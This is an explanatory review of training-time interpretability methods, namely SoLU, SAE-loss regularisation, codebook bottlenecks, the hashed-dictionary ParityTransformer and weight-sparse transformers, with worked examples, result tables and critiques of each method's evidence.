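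The researchers looked for signs of this in texts that activated a neuron at many different levels. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts. Unrelated texts were much more common among the weak activations after normalisation than before. The check was informal and unblinded and covered only one neuron, but the researchers thought the effect was large enough to be real.

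The recovery in performance also fits this explanation. If superposition helps a model predict text, suppressing it should reduce performance, and a way around the suppression should restore performance. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. They had originally added the normalisation to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and some of the recovery may have come from that.

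They still regard SoLU as an improvement, because it let them understand neurons that they had made almost no progress on before. In a one-layer model, for example, they found a neuron that fires on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its output weights raise the probability of mixed-case strings and lower that of common English words, which confirms the interpretation without relying on the texts that activate the neuron most. But someone who reads only the SoLU activations could wrongly believe that they understand every feature in the layer, while missing some that the predictions depend on.

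### Adding SAE losses to the model's loss

Lai and Heimersheim (2025), in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, let an SAE's loss shape the model as it trains. In machine learning, regularisation means adding a term to the loss that restrains the model in some way. Their term is the average loss of a set of SAEs attached to the model's layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lambda_i\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct},i}}{\|X_i\|}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity},i}\right)$$

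$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\lambda_i$ sets the weight of the SAE at layer $i$. $\|X_i\|$ is the length of the residual stream activations at that layer. The reconstruction loss is a squared error and the sparsity loss is an L1 penalty, both taken from Bricken and colleagues.

The model is a 4-layer GPT-2 with a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it predicts the works of Shakespeare one character at a time. Lai and Heimersheim use five SAEs, one before the first transformer block (an attention step followed by an MLP) and one after each block. They aim for about 10 active latents in each SAE during this training.

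The SAEs are outside the model's forward pass, so during training the model makes its predictions from its own activations. If it had a sparse bottleneck in its forward pass, it would make them from the reconstructions instead. The SAE losses affect the model only through their gradients.

Suppose the activation on some token is (3, 1) and the only active latent has the direction (1, 0), so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 1. Ordinary SAE training can reduce this error only by changing the SAE, but here training can also change the model. Ignoring the division by $\|X_i\|$, the derivative of the error with respect to the activation's second component is 2, so training moves that component towards zero. If the model's predictions don't depend on the component, the model stops producing it. Otherwise, the prediction loss opposes the change, and the outcome depends on $\lambda_i$.

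Joint training offers a new way to solve the problem in the two-number example, where the SAE used its only latent for the first number although the output depended on the second. The model could learn to stop producing the first number, which would leave its predictions unchanged and free the latent to carry the second.

But training might not find that solution. As long as the latent carries the first number, all of the squared error comes from the second, so the error's gradient pushes the model to drop the second number, the one its predictions depend on.

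### Results on the Shakespeare model

Lai and Heimersheim trained ten pairs of models, one regularised and one ordinary in each pair, for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. They then trained new SAEs on both models, using a range of settings, and compared the cross-entropy gap at each level of L0.

On most layers, the regularised model reliably gave a smaller gap for the same number of active latents. On layer 3, regularisation usually helped, but in some pairs it made the SAE worse. The post's introduction says the method improves SAEs on all layers, which is more accurate for the average than for each run.

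They also replaced the activations at every layer at once, which is a harder test, similar to the one Chen and colleagues ran with seven SAEs. The regularised models did better overall here too.

Surprisingly, the regularised models had a slightly lower prediction loss than the ordinary ones. Lai and Heimersheim suggest that the penalty may curb overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't help it on new text. The model overfits easily because its training data, the works of Shakespeare, is small and it passed over the text several times.

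If that explanation is right, the lower loss is weak evidence of how the penalty would affect a large language model. Such models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less to gain from a penalty that limits memorising. In the Shakespeare model, the benefit of less overfitting could be hiding harm that the penalty does to performance. Discouraging superposition can make performance much worse, as it did in SoLU without the extra normalisation.

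Reduced overfitting could also explain some of the improvement in the SAEs. A model that has memorised many passages may have activations that are harder to describe with a few latents. If so, any method that reduces memorising would help, including standard ones such as weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Comparing the SAE penalty with one of these methods, tuned to give the same prediction loss, would settle this. The ten pairs only compare training with and without the penalty, so they show that the penalty changed the model in a helpful way, but not how much of the help came from sparsity.

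Lai and Heimersheim chose large values of $\lambda_i$ to make the effect easy to see, not to get the best result. They know that values above some point harm the predictions, and they hadn't tried smaller values.

### Lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations

Training a model to reduce an SAE's loss can lower that loss without making the model more interpretable. The simplest way is to make all the activations smaller. If the activations and their reconstructions both shrink to a tenth of their size, the errors do too, and the squared error falls by a factor of 100.

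Shrinking the activations barely harms GPT-2's predictions, because layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before every attention and MLP step. The later layers' outputs stayed at full size in the end-to-end experiments, but joint training can change all the weights, so these outputs can shrink too. If the token embeddings and the outputs of every layer all become ten times smaller, the normalised vectors and the predictions stay the same. The only limit is the small constant that layer normalisation adds to the variance, which starts to matter when the activations are tiny.

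Lai and Heimersheim anticipated this problem and divide the reconstruction loss by the length of the activations to prevent it. To see how far this helps, suppose the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3.5) from two latents with values 3 and 3.5 and perpendicular directions of unit length. The last column gives the same quantities after everything has shrunk to a tenth of its size.

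| Quantity | Original size | One tenth of the size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Squared error ÷ length | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Squared error ÷ length squared | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L1 penalty | 6.5 | 0.65 |

Dividing by the length weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. When the scale falls tenfold, the squared error falls a hundredfold and the length falls tenfold, so their ratio still falls tenfold. A 1% reduction in scale lowers the squared error by about 2% and the ratio by 1%. The published formula divides by the length, but only dividing by the squared length would make the reconstruction term independent of scale.

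The L1 penalty also pushes the activations to shrink, because it is proportional to the latents' values and the formula doesn't rescale it. With unit-length decoder directions, the whole SAE penalty is therefore proportional to the size of the activations. A TopK SAE would avoid this part of the problem because it has no L1 penalty.

Dividing by the length also lets training lower the ratio by making the activations longer in a way that is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the 64 numbers in the residual stream have an average of zero and a typical size of 1, so the vector's length is 8. Adding 10 to every number raises the length to about 80. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so the layers after it receive the same input as before. The SAE can account for the extra 10 by adjusting the constants in its encoder and decoder, which leaves the squared error and the L1 penalty unchanged. The reconstruction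 term then falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, and would fall further if the error were divided by the squared length. Subtracting the mean before measuring the length would prevent this.

How strongly either incentive acts depends on whether gradients pass through $\|X_i\|$, which the formula doesn't specify. If the code treats the length as a constant, as Karvonen's fine-tune does with its weight α, there is no reward for inflating the vector. But the gradient towards shrinking it doubles, because it includes the fall in the squared error but not the fall in the length.

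The post doesn't report the lengths of the activations, so we can't tell how much they shrank or grew. Its main results don't depend on this. Making every activation ten times smaller changes neither L0 nor the cross-entropy gap if the researcher adjusts the new SAE's sparsity penalty, and the sweep over settings should largely make that adjustment. Uniform shrinkage would have made the SAE losses during training look better than they were, but it can't easily explain the better results after training.

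Uneven shrinkage is more of a worry because the model could put a feature into a very small part of the residual stream, where it adds almost nothing to the squared error, and let a later layer amplify it with large weights. Something similar seems to have happened in the SoLU models. An SAE trained on squared error would tend to drop such a feature, which would worsen the predictions and increase the cross-entropy gap. The gap got smaller on most layers, so such features probably aren't widespread, at least among those that matter for average predictions.

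### New SAEs and merged features

Joint training produces a set of SAEs along with the model, but Lai and Heimersheim left them out of their comparison. A reader of the post asked whether this was because an SAE trained with the model might seem more interpretable than it was. Lai replied that the original SAEs were quite good and he was using them in other experiments. Lai and Heimersheim trained new ones to show that the penalty had changed the model's weights.

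Training new SAEs from random weights, in the same way on both finished models, makes the result more convincing. The original SAEs could have done better than an ordinary model's SAEs just because they had trained for longer or because they and the model had adapted to each other.

However, results from new SAEs can't rule out that the model has changed in an unhelpful way. Lai and Heimersheim acknowledge that their measure relies on the assumption that better SAE results mean a more interpretable model. If each latent combined several features, a model could get lower L0 and a smaller gap while becoming harder to interpret.

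Suppose two features usually occur together, such as "this is a capital letter" and "this is part of a speaker's name". Each has a value of 1 when present, and their directions are perpendicular. When both are present, an SAE with a latent for each feature has an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs their sum perfectly, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of 1.41. But when only one feature is present, the merged latent's best reconstruction of (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. An SAE trained on a frozen model can avoid that error only by using two latents.

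In joint training, the model can remove the error by no longer representing the two features separately. If the distinction rarely matters for predicting the next character, this does little harm to the model's predictions. A new SAE trained on that model would have one latent where there used to be two, and the change would appear as an improvement on the graphs of L0 against the gap.

Lai and Heimersheim say they saw no evidence of merging when they worked with the latents, but they don't report a systematic test. Blind human ratings or automated interpretability scores for the two sets of models could have tested for this, especially if they had covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

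A related project, *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM*, suggests that the concern is realistic for such a small model. It describes a tool for tracing computations in a Shakespeare model of the same size, with 216,000 parameters. Its SAEs score well, with an L0 of about 10 and a gap below 0.05 nats at each layer, yet most of the latents in its circuits seem to mean different things at different activation strengths. One latent in layer 3 fires on the "y" of "my" at high values, but at medium values it responds more to a "y" in words that begin with "t" or contain an "h". Another, in layer 4, fires on so many unrelated things that it has no clear pattern, although in combination with a second latent it picks out the "U" in the name "ESCALUS".

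The project used end-to-end SAEs, and its description doesn't mention an SAE penalty in the model's training, so the mixed latents aren't evidence that joint training causes merging. They do show that latents can be hard to interpret one at a time even when L0 is low and the gap is small.

### What a larger model would require

The post reports results only for the Shakespeare model. Lai and Heimersheim would like to try GPT-2 small next, which they think may mean fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Training the SAEs and the model together takes so much compute that they don't expect the technique to become popular, except for building models that are as interpretable as possible.

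When a reader asked about the extra compute, Lai said only that it was quite a bit more. For a rough comparison, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in the later paper *SCALAR*, trained a model of the same shape on Shakespeare in at most 5 minutes, while each of their SAEs took about 30. That ratio wouldn't carry over directly to joint training or to larger models, but it shows that the SAEs take most of the training time in a model of this size.

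For GPT-2 small, an SAE with 46,080 latents, as in Braun and colleagues' experiments, would have about 71 million weights in its encoder and decoder. Placing one before the first block and one after each of the 12 blocks would take 13 SAEs with about 920 million weights in total, more than seven times the model's 124 million. Joint training would have to run and update all of them on every batch. SAEs trained afterwards need far fewer tokens than the model did, and a researcher can train them only for the layers of interest. Smaller dictionaries would reduce the compute needed for joint training, but they would also put more pressure on the model to merge or drop features.

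*SCALAR*, whose authors include both Lai and Heimersheim, does test GPT-2 small, but it trains the SAEs after the model. Its new SAE design shares latents between layers so that fewer connections between latents matter for the predictions. On a score that adjusts for the number of possible connections, the design improved on ordinary TopK SAEs by about 60% in the Shakespeare model and 39% in GPT-2 small. These figures don't predict how well SAE regularisation would work, because it is a different method. But SoLU's benefit was also much smaller in the largest model, and a result from a model with 216,000 parameters is a weak basis for expecting the same from a model hundreds of times larger.

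In the same discussion, Lai called Chen and colleagues' adapters a more practical approach and hoped to try them, but noted that such methods freeze either the SAE or the model while the other learns. He still sees a gap that joint training could fill, since it lets the two adjust to each other throughout.

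## Sparse layers that the model must compute through

Lai and Heimersheim's SAEs shaped their model's weights, but the model didn't use the SAEs' outputs to make predictions. The alternative is to make the model compute through the sparse layer. Let $a$ be an activation, $B$ a sparse layer and $f$ the part of the model that takes the activation as input. With a penalty, the model computes $f(a)$, and the training loss includes a term that penalizes differences between $B(a)$ and $a$. With a sparse bottleneck, the model computes $f(B(a))$, so $f$ doesn't receive any information that $B$ drops.

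A penalised model could hide a feature in a tiny component of its activations, which a later layer would then amplify. A layer that reads only $B(a)$ can't do this because it doesn't receive that component. The model may still have other paths that bypass $B$.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put bottlenecks into every layer of transformers that had already learned to predict text. A codebook is a list of learned vectors, called codes, usually 10,000 of them. For each token, the bottleneck computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code, picks the k most similar codes and passes on their sum:

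$$B(a) = \sum_{i\in S} c_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of k chosen codes. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). The similarities are 0.95, 0.82 and 0.32, so with k = 1 the next step receives (1, 0). An activation of (30, 10) would give the same output, because a code is either in the sum or not. An SAE latent also has a value. Elhage and colleagues worried that weak values could carry features unnoticed, which a code can't do because it has no value that could be weak.

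The bottleneck is very narrow. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys 91 bits and choosing 100 codes conveys 804, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 bits.

Choosing codes complicates training because a slight change in the activation usually doesn't change which codes are chosen, so the output stays the same and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Tamkin and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient to earlier layers as if the activation had gone through unchanged. Only the chosen codes receive a gradient.

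The loss is the model's ordinary prediction loss plus the squared error between the codebook's input and output. The squared error keeps the codes from growing, which cosine similarity alone wouldn't prevent. Its gradient updates only the codes. When the researchers let it update the model too, the model performed worse. Lai and Heimersheim, by contrast, relied on that gradient to change their model.

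### Why the model's weights had to change

Tamkin and colleagues also tried freezing the model and training only the codebooks. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models with codebooks on their attention heads. For the two text models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. The third model learns sequences from an artificial machine, and its accuracy is the share of valid moves.

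| What was trained | Children's stories, 1 layer | Artificial machine, 4 layers | Wikipedia, 24 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No codebooks | 59.3 | 96.8 | 50.5 |
| Codebooks and model | 57.9 | 96.4 | 46.2 |
| Codebooks and model, from random weights | 55.7 | 52.4 | 38.5 |
| Codebooks only, prediction loss | 47.1 | 58.5 | 31.2 |
| Codebooks only, reconstruction loss | 51.7 | 43.4 | 28.4 |

Freezing the weights did the most damage in the deeper models. The Wikipedia model has 384 codebooks, one for each of the 16 heads in its 24 layers, and each codebook passes a crude approximation to layers that were trained on exact vectors. If the weights can change, earlier layers can learn to produce activations close to the available codes, and later layers can learn to use those codes.

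The researchers didn't tune each variant thoroughly, and the results with frozen models don't show that ordinary models are hard to describe sparsely. SAEs do far better on frozen models, partly because their latents can take any positive value.

Retraining didn't recover all the performance lost by adding codebooks. With 8 codes per head, the 410-million-parameter Wikipedia model had a loss of 2.74 nats, compared with 2.41 after ordinary fine-tuning. That was slightly worse than the 2.72 reached by a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks. With 64 codes per head, the larger model's loss fell to 2.55.

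The artificial machine gives the clearest evidence that codes can match features, because its states are known. It has 100 states, each written as two digits and followed by one of ten others. In a model with 128 neurons per MLP layer and one active code per codebook, the researchers found codes that fired on particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. Replacing a state's codes in the MLP layers with those of another state shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. In the Wikipedia model, activating codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%.

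Replacing the code in a single MLP layer of the artificial-machine model had a much smaller effect. The codebooks act on the output of an attention head or an MLP before the model adds that output to the residual stream. The residual stream has no bottleneck, so a state written by one layer remains available when a researcher edits the code in another.

With one code per codebook on the attention heads alone, the same model made valid moves 96.4% of the time. Adding codebooks to the MLPs reduced this to 63.7%, and getting back to 95.8% required 128 codes per codebook. The attention-only version did well partly because its MLPs could still compute with ordinary dense activations. The Wikipedia model that the researchers steered also had codebooks only on its attention heads.

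### A dictionary computed from index numbers

Learned dictionaries use a lot of memory when every layer needs one. In a 24-layer model with a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, an encoder and decoder for 32,768 features per layer add about 3.2 billion weights to the 1.3 billion in the rest of the model.

The ParityTransformer, a design published in July 2026, avoids this by computing each feature's direction from the feature's number. It is a GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch with a bottleneck before every MLP. Its dictionary has no learned weights. If $d$ is the width of the residual stream, the direction of feature $i$ is

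$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,(-1)^{M\,\mathrm{bits}(i)}$$

Here $\mathrm{bits}(i)$ is the feature's number $i$ in binary, and $M$ is a fixed table of zeros and ones with one row for each position in the vector. The sign at a position depends on how many places have a 1 in both its row and $\mathrm{bits}(i)$. An even count gives a plus and an odd count a minus. The name comes from this even-or-odd check, which programmers call a parity.

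With $d$ = 8, each row has six bits. Feature 3 is 000011 in binary and feature 10 is 001010.

| Position | Row of $M$ | Feature 3 | Feature 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 000000 | + | + |
| 1 | 001001 | − | − |
| 2 | 010101 | − | + |
| 3 | 011110 | − | + |
| 4 | 100111 | + | − |
| 5 | 101010 | − | + |
| 6 | 110011 | + | − |
| 7 | 111100 | + | − |

In row 3, feature 3 has one 1 in common with the row, so its sign is minus, and feature 10 has two, so its sign is plus. Every entry has magnitude 1/√8, so both vectors have length 1. The vectors' signs agree in two positions and differ in six, so their cosine similarity is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5.

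Eight dimensions are too few for small overlaps, but the overlap shrinks as $d$ grows. The first half of each row is the position's number, and the second half is that number's inverse in a finite field, a system of arithmetic with only $d$ numbers in which every number except zero has an inverse. For rows built this way, a theorem from number theory guarantees that any two features' directions satisfy

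$$|\phi_i\cdot\phi_j| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}+\frac{1}{d}$$

For $d$ = 2,048, the limit is 0.0442 + 0.0005, or about 0.045. The table $M$ has 2,048 rows of 22 bits, which take up less than 6 kilobytes, and can generate about 4 million directions. This construction guarantees nearly perpendicular directions before training starts, whereas Miller and colleagues had to train their SAE towards them.

The guarantee covers pairs of features, but the model has 48 active at once. If they all have the value 1, and their overlaps with an inactive feature have random signs and a typical size of 0.022, that feature picks up interference of about √48 × 0.022, or 0.15. This is tolerable for strong features but could obscure weak ones.

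Fixed directions also have a drawback. Bricken and colleagues found that related features cluster in similar directions, but a hashed dictionary has no such clusters. The model has to learn to write each concept along a direction set by the hash.

### Choosing features level by level

Scoring every feature at every layer would still take a lot of compute, so the ParityTransformer searches its dictionary in stages. The first-level features are the residual stream's own coordinates (2,048 in the large model), and the 16 with the highest scores stay active. Each active feature has a limited number of children among the 32,768 hashed features of the second level. The bottleneck scores only the children of active features and keeps the best 32.

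One small model has a third level with 131,072 features. For each token, the 16 active features at the first level have 256 children each, so the bottleneck scores 4,096 features at the second level and keeps 32. Those 32 have 8,192 children at the third level, which the bottleneck scores to keep 64. Including the first level, it scores about 13,000 features per token instead of all 165,000.

Any competition of this kind can produce dead features. If some features score higher than others on nearly every token, they take all the places, and the rest stay unused throughout training. The ParityTransformer therefore standardises the scores before ranking them.

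Its developers also tried two auxiliary losses, one on reconstruction with a weight of 0.1 and one on variance with a weight of 0.05. They used these losses in only one model, the 1.3-billion-parameter PT-Large-2L-Aux, which is also the one they used in the main interpretability tests.

### Eight to fourteen times the training cost

The developers trained models of 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. They then measured how many tokens an ordinary dense model of the same size needed to reach about the same loss.

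| | Small | Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ParityTransformer's loss after 20 billion tokens | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Dense model's loss | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Dense model's tokens | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token, two levels | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Ratio of training cost | about 14 | about 8 |

The last row multiplies the two rows above it. The upper figure could easily be higher, because the developers matched the small dense model to the loss of the three-level ParityTransformer, which takes 2.06 times as long per token as a dense model. With 2.06, the small model's ratio is about 19.

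The learning-rate schedule matters even more. Models usually improve quickly when the learning rate falls at the end of training. In the first run of the large dense model, the developers planned for 26 billion tokens but stopped at 6.82 billion, when the loss was close enough and the learning rate had not yet started to fall. A second run, with a higher peak learning rate and a schedule that ended at 3 billion tokens, reached a close enough loss with less than half the data. The small dense run also stopped before the learning rate fell, at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens. The developers didn't repeat it with a better schedule, which would probably have needed fewer tokens. The drop from 9.4 to 6.7 is therefore no evidence that the overhead shrinks as models grow.

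As intended, the parity bottleneck makes sparse layers practical to run throughout the model. An ordinary TopK bottleneck at every layer of the large model would take 3.15 times as long per token as the dense model, and with three levels it ran out of memory on the developers' hardware.

The difference in compute is smaller for someone who would train SAEs on the dense model anyway. Training the large ParityTransformer took about 160 GPU-hours, eight times the roughly 20 that the dense model would take, but training all the SAEs for the comparison took about 64. However, SAE training is a one-time addition that matters less for a model with a long training run. Multiplying the training compute of a large commercial model by eight would be prohibitive for nearly any developer. Weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are mostly zero, have the same problem.

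### Probing, absorption and steering

The developers compared the large ParityTransformer's features with TopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the dense model, using SAEBench at layer 12. On sparse probing, the parity features scored 0.802, the TopK SAE 0.786 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.769. The lead of 0.016 over the TopK SAE exceeds Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference when the classifier uses five latents, but not when it uses one. Both thresholds account only for noise from rerunning the test. Results can also vary between training runs. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three seeds each, each seed produced a different winner on the one-latent test. The parity features' lead over the TopK SAE is close to a tie because it is small and comes from a single training run of each model.

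The parity features scored lower on automated interpretability, at 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891. These gaps are four to six times Chanin's threshold. The features that the model computes with were therefore harder to describe in words than those an SAE extracted afterwards.

The most striking score is for feature absorption, which was almost zero. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over from a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this fault among features that form a hierarchy. Usually the specific latent's direction has shifted to include the general one, so the SAE can represent both features with a single active latent. Hashed directions are fixed and can't shift this way, so the low score may come from the fixed dictionary rather than from anything the model learned by training with the bottleneck. The model could still use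 one hashed direction for both "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'", and a test for overlapping directions might miss that.

The parity features scored far below both SAEs on the remaining SAEBench tests in the comparison. This is only weak evidence against them, because SAEBench's developers don't recommend SCR, TPP or RAVEL for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

To test steering, the developers chose 100 concepts, such as religion and space, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the resulting texts. They steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense model at one, because each worked better that way. Peak concept relevance was 0.23 for the parity features and 0.18 for the dense model, and the parity features also kept the text fluent at higher steering strengths. However, 0.5 on the judge's scale means very subtle hints of the concept and 2 means the concept dominates the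 text, so neither method steered strongly on average.

### Flipping a prediction with a few edits

The developers' best evidence for more precise control comes from three small tasks. The model must continue "The nurse said that" with a pronoun, name the person who receives an object, or choose a later year for the end of a war. The researchers took pairs of prompts, such as one about a nurse and one about a doctor, and edited one, two or four features to move one prompt's activation towards the other's. They then checked whether the prediction flipped. The parity features needed fewer edits than four kinds of SAE on all three tasks.

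The two methods count edits differently, though. One parity edit can switch one feature off and another on. An SAE edit sets the value of a single latent, so the same change takes two edits. Comparing two parity edits with four SAE edits would be fairer.

The choice of layer may matter more. The developers chose the best layer for each task by replacing MLP or attention outputs at every token of the prompt. For the pronoun and year tasks, this led them to layer 1 of the dense model and layers 6 and 10 of the ParityTransformer. But they made the test edits only at the last token. In "The nurse said that", an edit at layer 1 changes only the position of "that". Later attention layers can still read "nurse" from its own position, so an SAE with excellent latents could fail this test.

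The results fit this explanation. The difference was smaller on the task about names, where the developers edited both models at layer 11. They attribute this to the task's reliance on attention, which has no bottleneck. Both explanations may be right. One could test them by replacing the whole activation at the last token with the other prompt's. If the prediction still didn't flip, no choice of features at that layer could have flipped it.

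### What goes around the bottleneck

The ParityTransformer's developers argue that its features are native to the model's computation, because the sparse code is the only input to each MLP. This is true of the MLPs, which can't respond to anything missing from the code, whereas an SAE latent might describe something that the model never uses. The MLPs still may not use every feature in the code.

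The rest of the model has no such restriction. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attention}(r)$$

$$r'' = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(B(r'))$$

where $r$ is the residual stream. The bottleneck $B$ changes what the MLP reads but removes nothing from the stream. Suppose $r'$ is (3, 1) and the sparse code keeps only the first number. The MLP works from (3, 0), but the stream still holds the 1, and the next layer's attention can use it. A feature could be missing from the code at every layer and still change the prediction.

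After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector, all the attention outputs and all the MLP outputs. Information can therefore travel from an early word to the prediction through attention alone, without passing through any bottleneck. If an attention head copies a name from earlier in a story and the model predicts that name again, a complete list of the active features may not explain the prediction. The features might show that a name is present, but not that attention copied it or how the head selected it over another name.

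The editing experiments don't isolate the path through the MLPs either. The researchers decoded the edited features into a vector and replaced the residual stream at the end of the layer with it. Later attention steps also take that vector as input, so a flipped prediction doesn't show that the MLPs' use of the features caused it.

There is some reason to think models would use these open paths for whatever doesn't fit a sparse code. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise that activations contain a dense component that is important to the computation but unsuited to sparse description. If they are right, training with a bottleneck before the MLPs would favour leaving that component to attention. In Tamkin and colleagues' artificial-machine model, the MLPs were the open path, and closing it reduced accuracy by a third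 at k = 1.

In early experiments, the ParityTransformer's developers closed the path through attention by putting the bottleneck before it. The loss was similar, but the features were less interpretable, so they dropped the idea. They think it is much less clear how attention should be broken into parts. A concept layer just before the output, as in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, restricts what reaches the prediction but not how the earlier layers compute it.

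Information can also pass through the bottleneck in a form that is hard to read. Unlike codes, parity features have values. The choice of which features are active, 16 of 2,048 and 32 of 32,768, conveys at most about 494 bits. If each of the 48 values takes 16 bits, they can carry up to 768 more bits. A researcher who looks only at which features are active could miss more than half of the information the bottleneck can carry.

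One could measure how much the ParityTransformer depends on its open paths by running it on one text while fixing every sparse code to its value from another, then checking how far the predictions still follow the first text. If the predictions hardly followed it, the features would account for most of the model's behaviour, and the claim that the features are native would extend well beyond the MLPs.

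### Equal loss, unequal data

In the main comparisons, the ParityTransformer had been trained on 20 billion tokens and the dense model on 3 billion. Matching the two on loss makes sense for measuring the extra resources the ParityTransformer needs to perform equally well. It also keeps a model from doing better on the interpretability tests just because it is more capable. The developers report that the ParityTransformer matched or beat the dense model on other benchmarks, and they see no obvious ceiling on its capabilities. But neither model was near its limit, and the dense model had been trained on just over two tokens per parameter. The comparison doesn't show whether the ParityTransformer would still match the dense model if both had far more data.

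Unequal data also complicates comparisons of interpretability, because a model that has seen nearly seven times as much text may have clearer features whatever its design. One of the developers' own experiments suggests that more training does improve the features. They fine-tuned small ParityTransformers to follow the word "deploy" with "confidential", then used the models' features to search a collection for the documents that had taught them to do so. Searches using the features of a model trained on 20 billion tokens generally found more of these documents than searches using those of a model with the same design trained on 10 billion.

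The bias could also run the other way, because a dense model with more training might pack more features into the same space, making an SAE's task harder. Training the dense model on all 20 billion tokens and fitting SAEs to it would show which effect is larger. That comparison would also be flawed, because the dense model would predict text better than the ParityTransformer. But if the parity features did better than the SAE features from both dense models, neither the extra data nor a difference in capability could easily explain the result.

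## Transformers trained to be sparse themselves

The ParityTransformer limits which features reach its MLPs, but its weight matrices are dense, so each neuron still connects to nearly all its possible inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which researchers can follow without training a separate dictionary.

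### Keeping most weights at zero

The models are GPT-2-style transformers that predict Python code. After every optimiser update, Gao and colleagues keep the largest-magnitude entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually from 100% to its target, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A weight set to zero still gets a gradient, so it can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix keeps only the three largest of its four weights in magnitude, and after an update they are 0.80, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.02. The 0.02 is set to zero. If the next update changes only that weight, adding 0.04, it is kept and the 0.03 is set to zero instead. But a zeroed weight starts from zero at every step, so only a single large enough update can bring it back. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore alternative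 sets of connections more efficiently.

They also make activations mildly sparse, keeping 1 in 4 wherever a layer reads or writes. One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the next-token scores based only on the latest token. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

A circuit is the part of a model that performs a particular task. Here its nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

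To find a circuit, they freeze the model and give every node a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data (mean ablation). They train these numbers to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on how many nodes are kept. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

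This shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task when everything else is fixed. They also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone. Performance then gets much worse, so the model needs those nodes.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on one attention head, which computes a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current token. The head outputs an average of the values, weighted towards tokens whose keys match the query.

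An early MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The final token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Suppose the query times the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. Suppose also that its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and that the other tokens' values are 0. The head then outputs about +0.98 or −0.98. The output weights turn a positive number into a double closing mark and a negative number into a single one.

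The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit just by following edges, without examples of the task. They are less optimistic about finding a circuit that counts brackets this way, because its six main channels have 283 edges.

The bracket circuit is a good test of their understanding, though. It determines whether to close one list or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because pruning didn't select the circuit for predicting this failure.

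### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Averaged across tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of the dense model with the same pretraining loss. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models by design. For example, ten neurons that read from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model and far fewer in a sparse one.

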